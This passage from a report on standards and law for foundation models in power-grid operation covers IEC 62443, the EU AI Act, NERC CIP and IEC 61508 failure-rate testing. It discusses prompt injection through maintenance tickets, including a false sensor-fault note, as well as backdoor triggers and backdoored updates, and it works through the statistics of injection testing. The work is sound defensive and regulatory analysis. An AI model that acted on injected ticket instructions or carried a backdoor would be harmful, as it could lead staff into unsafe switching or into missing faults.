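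The most useful documentation for the company would cover the sources of the training data, the model's limitations and its likely failure modes. TS 104 223 recommends but does not require that the provider pass the documentation on to customers. Unless the contract requires disclosure, the provider could therefore meet the standard without telling the company anything about what is in the training data.

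Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The update that hid moderate faults by changing the time-series model's *σ* would probably look minor to the provider. EN 304 223 is a security standard, so it also provides little evidence about a model that misses a slow cooling failure when no attacker is involved.

### The plant-security standard

IEC 62443, from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a series of standards for the security of industrial automation. It predates foundation models and has no separate category for them. Its great strength is dividing the security work among the organisations that build and run a plant.

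The product maker has to follow a secure development process (part 4-1) and give its components certain technical capabilities (part 4-2). The integrator has to show that it can securely assemble products into a working system (part 2-4), and the finished system must meet its own requirements (part 3-3). The operator runs a security programme (part 2-1). Part 3-2 covers the risk assessment, which the operator has to approve.

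A foundation model's provider has no separate role in this scheme. The vendor counts as the product maker and has to manage the security risks of components it buys from others. The vendor may find this hard if the provider won't disclose how it trained the model.

The assessors first define which system the risk assessment covers. They make an initial estimate of the worst consequences, divide the system into zones and conduits, and compare the estimated risk with what the operator is willing to tolerate. Where the risk is too high, they examine threats and weaknesses in detail. They then set a target security level for each zone, with higher levels corresponding to more capable attackers, and record the resulting requirements and assumptions.

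| Security level | The zone should withstand | Example at the transmission company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | A contractor opens the wrong transformer's settings |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills | Somebody tries a leaked password |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems | A skilled group alters readings inside a substation |
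| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation | A state spends a year preparing a backdoored update |

A zone can have different levels for different kinds of protection. The company might want level 3 for the integrity of the time-series model's data but only level 1 for confidentiality. The standard also distinguishes the target level from the level a product can reach and the level the plant achieves. A server capable of level 3 may achieve only level 1 if an engineer leaves the default password in place. The evidence for a zone therefore includes its target, the maker's test results for each component, and an inspection of the installed system.

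The company also has to decide what the assessed system includes. The system should include the assistant, because staff switch equipment on its advice. An assessor could otherwise leave it out as ordinary office software, since it is on the business network.

### Testing one requirement on the assistant

Input validation is a good requirement for testing how the standard applies to a language model. Part 4-2 requires a component to validate the syntax, length and content of any input that controls the process, or that arrives through an external interface and directly affects what the component does. The requirement is the same at all four security levels.

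It works well for oil temperature. An assessor could send letters instead of digits, a number thousands of digits long, and a reading of 700°C, and the software should reject all three. A falsified reading of 88°C would pass, but other requirements, such as authenticating the sending device, deal with that attack.

For a maintenance ticket, the software can check that the text uses permitted characters and isn't too long, but it can't do much about the content. The attack in the earlier example was a note that attributed an alarm to a known sensor fault. An honest contractor might write the same note, so checking for a range of valid values can't distinguish the honest note from the false one.

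Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved the problem by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database always treats the text as data. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the ticket as one sequence of text. Training can teach it to keep them apart most of the time, but the requirement makes no allowance for failures.

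The result depends on the assessor. A lenient one would pass the assistant after checking only that the software rejects malformed tickets, even though injected instructions still get through. A strict one might fail every language model that reads free text, including one that resists 99% of attacks. Neither verdict would do much to help the company choose between two products.

The requirement fits much better one step later, when the assistant submits a switching plan, because the company's checking software already validates such plans. This validation doesn't help with the false note, which contains no plan. Other requirements in the series need little adaptation, because an assessor can check the integrity of a model file, the access rights of the assistant's account or the completeness of a log much as they would for any other software.

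### A certified process and a tested model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation controls its AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it. An auditor will ask for an AI policy, a risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks, an assessment of the system's impact on people, and records of internal audits and management reviews. The organisation must also list the standard's controls that it applies and justify any it leaves out. If the organisation passes the audit, a certification body issues a certificate, typically for three years with yearly checks.

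Suppose the company's vendor has such a certificate when it ships the update that changes *σ*. The auditor finds that the vendor assessed the risk, tested the new version on its own data, found it better on average and had the right manager approve it. The certificate remains valid, even though the company's alarm limit no longer catches moderate faults. The auditor hasn't made a mistake, because the certificate is evidence that the vendor follows its process, and that process did not include a test on this company's transformers.

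Evidence about a particular model has to name the version, the setting, the test and the result. For instance, the company could put 300 injected instructions into tickets and find that the assistant, with its filters and tools in place, follows none of them. If the true success rate of such attacks were *p*, the probability of seeing no success in 300 independent attempts would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

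This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company could be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%. For a test with no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

The result is much more specific than a certificate, but it applies only to attacks like the 300 in the test. A persistent attacker would rewrite the failed attacks and try again, as in the *IterInject* tests. The result is also no longer valid once the provider changes the model.

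A sound process is useful because it increases the chance that somebody will test the next version too. The company should give most weight to the test results when deciding whether to connect a model, and more weight to the vendor's process when signing a ten-year contract. It should also read the scope of any certificate, which may cover a different product or only one of the vendor's offices. IEC 62443 certification can provide both kinds of evidence, since certification bodies assess a maker's development process under part 4-1 and individual components under part 4-2. For a language model, though, a component certificate is only as reliable as the tests used to grant it, as input validation shows.

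### Flexible outcomes or minimum requirements

NIST's frameworks and the joint guidance mostly state outcomes and let each organisation choose how to achieve them. Inside Privacy's legal commentary on the Cyber AI Profile, *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence*, notes that this flexibility lets organisations use the same guidance whether their security programmes are new or mature. The flexibility also matters because a method that suits a national grid company could be too demanding for a small water utility.

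The first draft of NIST's profile gave every outcome a priority from 1 to 3, but NIST would rather drop these priorities, for several reasons. It argues that a hospital, a shop and a power company face different risks, and that an organisation that needed money for an outcome ranked 3 might struggle to justify the request. Organisations that use two profiles would also have to reconcile two rankings, and might do so in different ways. AI also changes quickly enough that a priority today may soon be routine practice.

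Some commenters wanted more certainty and suggested agreeing on minimum standards for telemetry, configuration manifests (records of the software and settings in use), provenance checks, agent privileges, and tests that a system has properly recovered after an incident. Without such minimums, a vendor can select its own evidence that a product aligns with a framework. The flexibility therefore helps small operators without AI specialists least, because they have to judge whether that evidence is enough.

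Part of the industry also wants firmer rules. In November 2026, the Operational Technology (OT) Cybersecurity Coalition published 18 recommendations, including stronger secure-by-design requirements, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and better funding for operators with few resources (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The coalition represents companies that sell OT security, so its members would profit from such requirements. It has also partnered with the International Society of Automation (Mimoso, *Tatyana Bolton on IEC 62443 as a Global OT Security Standard*).

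The coalition cites a survey that supports its case. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. If the survey is at all representative, many operators could not rely for long on the manual fallback that CISA and its partners recommend, and more voluntary guidance would not fund the staff they would need.

NIST has strong arguments against ranking security practices for every industry at once, but they are much weaker against requiring a short list of records. Any operator can record which version of a model it runs and which documents an assistant retrieved, and these requirements will not go out of date when models improve. Compulsory scores are harder to defend, because a required detection rate would encourage vendors to pick easy test data. NIST accepts that setting priorities can work well in a profile for a single sector.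 The planned critical-infrastructure profile could therefore be more demanding than the Cyber AI Profile, although it will have to serve sectors with very different equipment.

Until NIST finishes that profile, the company has to combine evidence from several documents, each with its own gaps.

| Instrument | Evidence required | Who produces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Business case, AI inventory, test results, logs, thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, incident plan | Operator, with information from the vendor | Numerical pass marks, certification |
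| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2.0 in draft) | Documented risks, measurements in realistic conditions, a way to disengage the system | Any developer or user of AI | An acceptable level of risk, detail on OT |
| NIST critical-infrastructure profile (concept only) | None yet | Operators, developers and suppliers, as planned | Everything until a draft appears |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596 (preliminary draft) | Current and target security outcomes, with a plan for the gap | Any organisation that uses AI | Minimum standards, detail on particular plants |
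| NIST control overlays (in development) | Records, interviews and tests for each selected control | Organisation that runs or develops the AI system | Physical consequences of a wrong output |
| NIST SP 800-82 (revision 4 in draft) | Asset inventory, network architecture, monitoring records | Operator | Any prominent guidance on AI |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (formerly TS 104 223) | Design audit trail, security tests, model fingerprints, usage logs | Developer and system operator | Functional safety, faults without an attacker |
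| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, audit and review records | Organisation seeking certification | Proof that a particular model is secure |
| IEC 62443 | Zone risk assessment, target levels, component tests, inspection of the installed system | Product maker, integrator and operator | A workable test for free-text input, a role for the model provider |

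## What does the law oblige operators and suppliers to show?

Binding law restricts the transmission company's choice of evidence, which voluntary guidance leaves open. In the European Union, the main law on the company's models is the AI Act, which sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. It treats the vendor as the "provider" of the finished product and the company as its "deployer". The developers of the underlying models have separate, lighter duties.

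### When a model becomes a safety component

Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The definition excludes software used solely for non-safety purposes, such as user assistance or better performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

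Lawmakers feared that the old wording would class too many systems as high-risk. The power industry shared this worry, and its European association, Eurelectric (2025), had asked lawmakers to leave out "supportive or peripheral algorithms".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are narrower still. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for instance by detecting dangerous conditions, finding worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, or supervising another safety system.

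A member state must also have designated the operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. The same system at an undesignated company falls outside point 2, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, and a company with 400 large transformers would almost certainly be among them. The company can demand compliance with the high-risk requirements in its tender without telling the vendor its status.

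Components used solely for cybersecurity are excluded, so a tool that searches network traffic for intruders is not high-risk under point 2, even though an intruder could cause a blackout. A product that looked for both intruders and overheating transformers could not rely on the exclusion.

Article 6(3) also exempts Annex III systems that have little influence on decisions. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from past decision patterns, and preparatory tasks. Software that sorts maintenance tickets into folders would qualify. Under the Commission's draft, scoring an input is more than a narrow procedural task, and making a specific recommendation is more than preparation. Neither of the company's models could easily use the exemption, although the search engine it considered instead of the assistant could.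 A vendor that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Classifying the company's two models

Some of the European Commission's examples support one conclusion about the time-series model, and others support the opposite. The examples appear in the draft guidelines and in the Commission's online summary, *Critical Infrastructure*.

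| Commission's example | High-risk? | Resemblance to the time-series model |
|---|---|---|
| Grid anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Staff use its alarms to decide whether to disconnect a transformer |
| Detection of heavy objects on weak bridges, as an additional safeguard | Yes | The grid can run without it |
| Warnings of coming outages, as one of several precautions | No | Fixed temperature limits and relays also protect the transformer |
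| Grid anomaly detection whose results a person checks | No | Staff check every alarm |

The last example is hard to reconcile with the same draft's statement that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls within Annex III. The third example is hard to reconcile with recital 55 of the Act, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces. The Commission excludes the warning system partly because it is "not essential" for safe operation, but the recital describes safety components as things the infrastructure can function without.

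The Commission's advice to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm is probably the most useful guide. The company left its fixed limits active in SCADA, and many of its transformers have Buchholz relays that need no network data. With these backups in place, the time-series model is probably not high-risk. That could well change if the company removed the fixed limits, or inspected transformers less often because the model was monitoring them.

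The assistant's explanations look like user assistance and are probably outside the category. Its switching suggestions may fall inside it, because the Commission's first example mentions shutdown procedures and a wrong switching step could energise a line on which a crew is working. The amended Act includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and requiring human approval doesn't exempt the vendor's system. However, the power-flow check and the company's own switching procedures make it less likely that a bad draft leads directly to an injury.

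The vendor also may not be able to treat the two products separately. Under the draft guidelines, AI systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision count as one system, and the assistant bases its switching suggestions on the model's alarms. A cautious vendor would therefore prepare the whole product to meet the high-risk requirements, or sell the assistant without the switching function.

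A firm answer may take years. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) had not been finalised as of September 2026. Even the final version will not be binding because, as the draft acknowledges, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Classification also depends on the purpose the vendor declares. Suppose the vendor sells the time-series model for maintenance planning, and the company uses it as its only overheating alarm. This change of purpose may transfer the vendor's legal duties to the company. The vendor must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a statement in the vendor's terms could leave the company without the information it needs to meet its new duties.

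### The evidence for a high-risk system

If the product is high-risk, the vendor has to produce most of the evidence.

| Duty | What the vendor must show | Example at the transmission company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A process that continues throughout the life cycle, with tests against limits set in advance | A maximum number of missed faults, chosen before the trial |
| Data governance | Where training and test data came from, and what they lack | Few records from transformers over 40 years old |
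| Technical documentation | Design, test results and later changes | How the model estimates its normal error *σ* |
| Logs | Automatic records of relevant events | Which manuals the assistant used for an answer |
| Human oversight | Ways to understand, disregard and stop the system | A switch that turns off the model but not the SCADA alarms |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declared accuracy, and protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples | Results with falsified oil temperatures |
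| Post-market monitoring | A plan for collecting performance data from customers | Monthly false-alarm counts sent to the vendor |

The company has fewer duties than the vendor. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Faults in power transformers can develop over years, so the company should keep those logs for longer. Deployers of infrastructure systems don't have to carry out the fundamental-rights impact assessment that the Act requires for some other uses.

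The Act requires accuracy to be "appropriate" to the system's purpose but sets no numerical threshold, so the vendor proposes a figure and defends it. This is sensible for a law that covers uses as different as recruitment and water pressure monitoring. But as with the joint guidance, two vendors could comply with very different rates of missed faults.

The vendor of an infrastructure system covered by Annex III assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outside body has to check the evidence before sale. The new list of categories for outside assessors, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers regulated products and biometric systems but has no entry for infrastructure. A national authority can demand the documents later. The company should therefore treat a CE mark as a formal promise that the vendor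 can be fined for breaking, and ask for the underlying test results.

The vendor has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Whether the update that raised *σ* counts depends on what the vendor originally declared. It would probably count if the vendor had declared what share of moderate faults the model detects, because the update lowers that share. If the vendor had declared only the average forecast error, the update could look like a harmless improvement.

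### What model developers must pass on

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The developer must provide technical documentation to vendors that build the model into their products. It covers the model's capabilities and limitations and the type and origin of the training data. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. The company gets the technical documentation only if the contract provides for that. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

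These rules probably do not cover the time-series model. Under the rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that produces only forecasts does not meet the second condition, however many industries use it.

If the product is high-risk, another rule can fill part of the gap by requiring the vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Since the Omnibus, a breach of this duty can bring a fine. But the rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The developer of an open time-series model may therefore not have to give the vendor any of this, even though the product relies on that model to detect faults.

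### Later dates and unfinished standards

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave vendors as little as three months to use it before the first duties apply.

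Whatever the classification, both the vendor and the company must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The training records that the company keeps for the joint guidance would be good evidence of its measures.

Harmonised standards would make compliance easier to demonstrate. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a vendor that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The standards for high-risk AI were still to come in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). In the meantime, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can support a vendor's case, but it doesn't create this presumption.

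Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A state-owned grid company would need to check whether it counts as a public authority. The exemption could encourage other operators to install a product early and then avoid major updates, even ones that fix security flaws. It is also unclear whether a new model version inside an otherwise unchanged product is a significant design change. An operator can avoid this question by requiring the evidence for high-risk systems in its contract from the start.

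### Security laws and incident reports

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, the vendor will have to assess a product's security risks, maintain a list of its software components (a software bill of materials) and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The vendor must show the list to authorities on request but can decide whether customers see it. An assistant sold purely as a cloud service may fall outside this law.

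Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The vendor therefore doesn't have to prove cybersecurity twice, but meeting those conditions doesn't show that the model detects faults.

NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security, applies to the company itself through national law. The company has to show that its management approved and oversees its security measures, and that these cover incident handling, business continuity and the supply chain. NIS2 refers specifically to direct suppliers. The company's contract is with the vendor, so under a narrow reading of the rule it could comply without examining either model developer.

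Suppose the false note about a sensor fault leads staff to keep an overheating transformer in service until it burns out and a city loses power. Under NIS2, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The CER Directive also requires a first notification within 24 hours.

If the assistant is a high-risk system, the company must also inform the vendor immediately. In its 2025 draft guidance, the Commission interprets this as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The vendor must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, within ten days if someone may have died, or within two days if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether a six-hour blackout is "irreversible", but a destroyed transformer would probably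 qualify as serious harm to property anyway.

The draft guidance would remove much of this duplication. Latham & Watkins explain in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* that in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as infrastructure, the AI Act would require reports only for violations of fundamental rights. However, the Act grants this relief to system providers that are subject to the equivalent rules, and the company's vendor may not be subject to NIS2 even though the company is.

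The vendor also can't change the system in a way that would affect a later investigation until it has informed the authorities. Other customers may be waiting for a fix, so the vendor has a good reason to report quickly. If a hacker was actively exploiting a flaw in the product, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires the vendor to send an early warning within 24 hours. This duty took effect on 11 September 2026. It would not apply if an assistant simply confused two breakers.

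### The rules for the US power grid

If the company ran its grid in the United States, its main obligations would come from the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and they become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Auditors ask for dated records, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards apply to software whether or not it contains AI.

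The strictest US rules cover devices whose loss, degradation or misuse would affect reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. The time-series model detects faults that usually develop over hours, so its server may not qualify. But a server on the same protected network as critical devices has to meet many of the same requirements. Companies must also disregard redundancy in the affected equipment when they apply this definition. Backups that help keep the model out of the EU's high-risk category may therefore make no difference in the United States.

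CIP-010 requires companies to keep a baseline for each covered system, recording its operating system or firmware, application software, open network ports and security patches. Before changing the baseline, the company must authorise the change and determine which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, it must verify those controls and update the record within 30 days. For the most critical systems, it must also test the change beforehand and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

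The standard doesn't mention model weights. A vendor could replace the weights without changing the software's version number, and a baseline that lists only the version would still look correct. The company should therefore also record the fingerprint of the weights file. If a provider updates a model automatically inside the protected network, the company can't authorise the change first and would probably be in violation.

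Full compliance with CIP would not have revealed the lost alarms after the *σ* update, because CIP-010 requires companies to test security controls but not to measure missed faults. A company that already follows CIP-010 can add a test on old fault records at little extra cost.

CIP-013 requires a company to have a plan for supply-chain risks that covers how vendors report security incidents and vulnerabilities, how the company verifies software, and how it controls vendors' remote access. The standard applies to the more critical systems but not to every other device on their network, and the time-series model's server may be one of the devices it leaves out. In September 2025, the federal regulator told NERC to close this gap.

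Since 2024, the standards have allowed companies to keep protected information in the cloud if they can show who is able to obtain and use it, so Choi's "No cloud" summary of the rules is slightly too strong. Running a critical control system there is much harder, because the rules assume that a company can identify each device and control physical access to it. NERC has a project to write rules for cloud services. The company's assistant is on the business network, probably outside most of the CIP standards, but any document that would help an intruder attack the control systems remains protected information wherever the assistant stores it.

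NERC also requires companies to report a serious cyber incident within one hour of determining that one has occurred. A switching plan that a model hallucinated without an attacker's involvement would not count as such an incident, though a resulting blackout could require other reports.

The 2026 executive orders on AI appear to add no duties for infrastructure operators. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so they normally affect a private grid company only through a later rule or contract. The June order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The September order concerned the government's use of the term "super intelligence".

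Government action can still interrupt an operator's access to a model. Lawfare also reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An assistant that depended on either model would have been unavailable for almost three weeks.

### Australia's broader duty

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has no special category for AI. Operators of many kinds of infrastructure, including electricity networks, must maintain a written risk management programme covering cyber threats, staff, suppliers, and physical and natural hazards. They must minimise material risks as far as reasonably practicable and submit an annual board-approved report. They must also report a cyber incident with a significant impact within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, and one with a lesser relevant impact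 within 72 hours.

This approach avoids the European dispute over what a safety component is. If a wrong answer from the assistant could seriously disrupt supply, the risk belongs in the programme even if the software only advises. But the Act doesn't list the evidence an AI product needs, so a company could describe the assistant in one vague paragraph, and an auditor would have no list of required tests to check it against.

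### Evidence from frontier developers

Several US states regulate the developers of the most powerful models, which may include the developer of the company's language model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

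These documents can help an operator choose a supplier. A published restriction on industrial control would be a clear warning, and an audit could reveal that a developer doesn't follow its own security procedures. If the developer protects its weights poorly, a backdoored update becomes more plausible.

But the laws concern harm on a larger scale. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out by a model without meaningful human oversight. A model that names the wrong breaker once in 200 answers could still comply. The developers also test a general model, without the company's manuals, filters or power-flow check.

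SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes the time-series model and probably any small language model the company would run on its own server. Even if a model is covered, the company may never learn about a relevant failure, because developers report incidents to the state, and California exempts those reports from its public-records law. To be told about such incidents, the company needs a contract that requires its vendor to report them, and the vendor needs the same commitment from the developer.

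## Can a foundation model meet functional-safety standards?

The laws mostly leave vendors and operators to propose how many missed faults are acceptable. Functional-safety standards set numerical targets because they cover equipment that must act when something is about to injure people or damage property. The general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), can apply in any sector, so the transmission company would use it. IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 for process plants such as refineries and gas works and keeps the same targets.

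### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, so that the vessel doesn't burst. The function includes the pressure sensor, the decision logic and the valve.

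Engineers estimate the risk without the safety function and decide how much the function must reduce it. If a fatal accident would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, a function that fails one in every 80 times it is needed reduces this to about once in 800 years. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
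|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the probabilities per demand apply to functions that act no more than about once a year, and the hourly rates apply to those that act more often or continuously.

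The standard requires two kinds of evidence because equipment fails in two ways. Sensors and valves wear out at random, and engineers can use their makers' failure statistics to calculate a failure rate for the chain and compare it with the target. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the specification, design or maintenance, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard guards against them by requiring a controlled development process, from hazard analysis to later modifications, with stricter methods at higher levels. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in which the main cause was a faulty specification in 44% of cases and a change after the equipment entered service in another 20%.

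### A model without a specification

In conventional safety software, an assessor can trace a requirement ("open the valve at 2.6 bar") to a line of code and the test for that line. A pretrained time-series model has no line of code for an overheating electrical transformer, and nobody specified in advance what the model should output for every pattern of readings. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, lists this missing specification among the main obstacles to verification. It also warns that training can bias a model towards common cases and away from extreme but critical ones, which is a particular problem for a safety function because it has to work in those extreme cases.

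The company also can't provide the process evidence. The provider trained the model on data from many fields, probably before anyone planned to use it on power transformers, so no hazard analysis of this use guided the training. The company can control its own alarm limits, documents and tests, but it can't supervise training that is already finished.

The existing text of IEC 61508 provides little basis for certifying a language model. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), its software part marks AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, because AI can make a design less simple, predictable and testable. The entry covers only AI that corrects faults, and a developer may still use a technique that is not recommended if the assessor accepts the reasons.

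A provider's good record doesn't fill the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much past successes with a development method should raise confidence in the next product. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* projects should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%, provided the new product closely resembles the old ones.

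### How many failure-free demands are enough?

If the process evidence is weak, the company might try to measure the failure rate directly. Suppose a model fails on each demand with probability *p*, and that demands are independent of one another. The probability that it passes *n* demands in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the test has to be long enough that a model with failure rate *p* would pass it at most 5% of the time:

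(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the smallest sufficient number is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. This gives 299 demands for *p* = 0.01, 2,995 for 0.001 and 29,956 for 0.0001. An annex to IEC 61508 contains almost the same numbers (300, 3,000 and 30,000 for SIL 1, 2 and 3), as Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, show. The annex aims for the stricter end of each band. To show only that a function is somewhere inside the SIL 1 band, with *p* below 0.1, 29 demands would do.

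For the transmission company's time-series model, a demand is a transformer that is overheating. With 400 transformers and the invented rate used earlier, one serious fault per 200 transformers a year, the company would see two demands a year. It would wait about 150 years for 299 demands and about 1,500 years for 2,995. The 576,000 daily scores don't shorten the wait, because a normal reading doesn't test whether the model can detect a fault.

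Two papers from 1993 showed that this difficulty is general. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, without other information, a program that has run for *t* hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another *t*, so a year without failure gives even odds of a second. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the first failure would be expected after more than a million years of testing one copy, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once.

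Both papers are about extremely low failure rates, though they are sometimes read as proof that nobody can measure software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can support modest targets, and SIL 1 is a modest target. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. The time-series model fits this exception. At 13 milliseconds per input, the speed that Wen and Chen measured for the pretrained model MOMENT, one graphics card could score 30,000 simulated six-hour faults in under two days. The assistant is slower to test because somebody has to judge its answers. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check a switching plan, 2,995 plans take about 500 hours, which is a lot of work but possible.

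### What breaks the count

The 30,000 simulated faults count as 30,000 demands only if they are independent and resemble those that will occur in operation. Suppose the company makes them by slightly varying ten recorded faults, and the variations don't affect whether the model detects a fault. The test then contains only ten independent demands. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.26, so a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence.

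The timing of a test can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If an engineer starts it on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. A transformer model could look equally reliable after four mild summers if it hasn't yet been through a severe heatwave.

The value of *p* is an average over ordinary conditions, so an adversary can make the model fail at a much higher rate than *p*. If the model misses one fault pattern in a million, 30,000 random tests will probably not find it, but an intruder who finds it can imitate it every time. The probability of failure for that attack is 1. The same applies to a backdoor trigger. The company therefore needs separate evidence about attacks, because the test count is evidence only about accidents.

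A model update resets the count to zero unless someone can justify carrying the old results over. Daniels and Tudor make this point about any software change. Carrying results over is harder to justify for a model whose weights have all changed slightly than for a program with one edited line. If the provider released two versions a year, each would encounter about one real fault before it was replaced.

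Running two different models would help with this arithmetic only to the extent that they miss different faults. If each missed one fault in 100, independently, both would miss the same fault only once in 10,000. But both 1993 papers reject the assumption of independence, because some inputs are difficult for every version of a program. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis in which a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version, a useful gain but far smaller than independence would give. Foundation models may do worse, since their providers often train them on the same public data.

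Daniels and Tudor would go further and abandon failure rates for software. They point out that aviation's software standard doesn't accept such rates, while IEC 61508 does. Their examples are good reasons to distrust a clean record by itself, but a test of 3,000 varied faults can still expose a poor model. An operator that refused to count failures would lose that information.

### Sorting AI by its use

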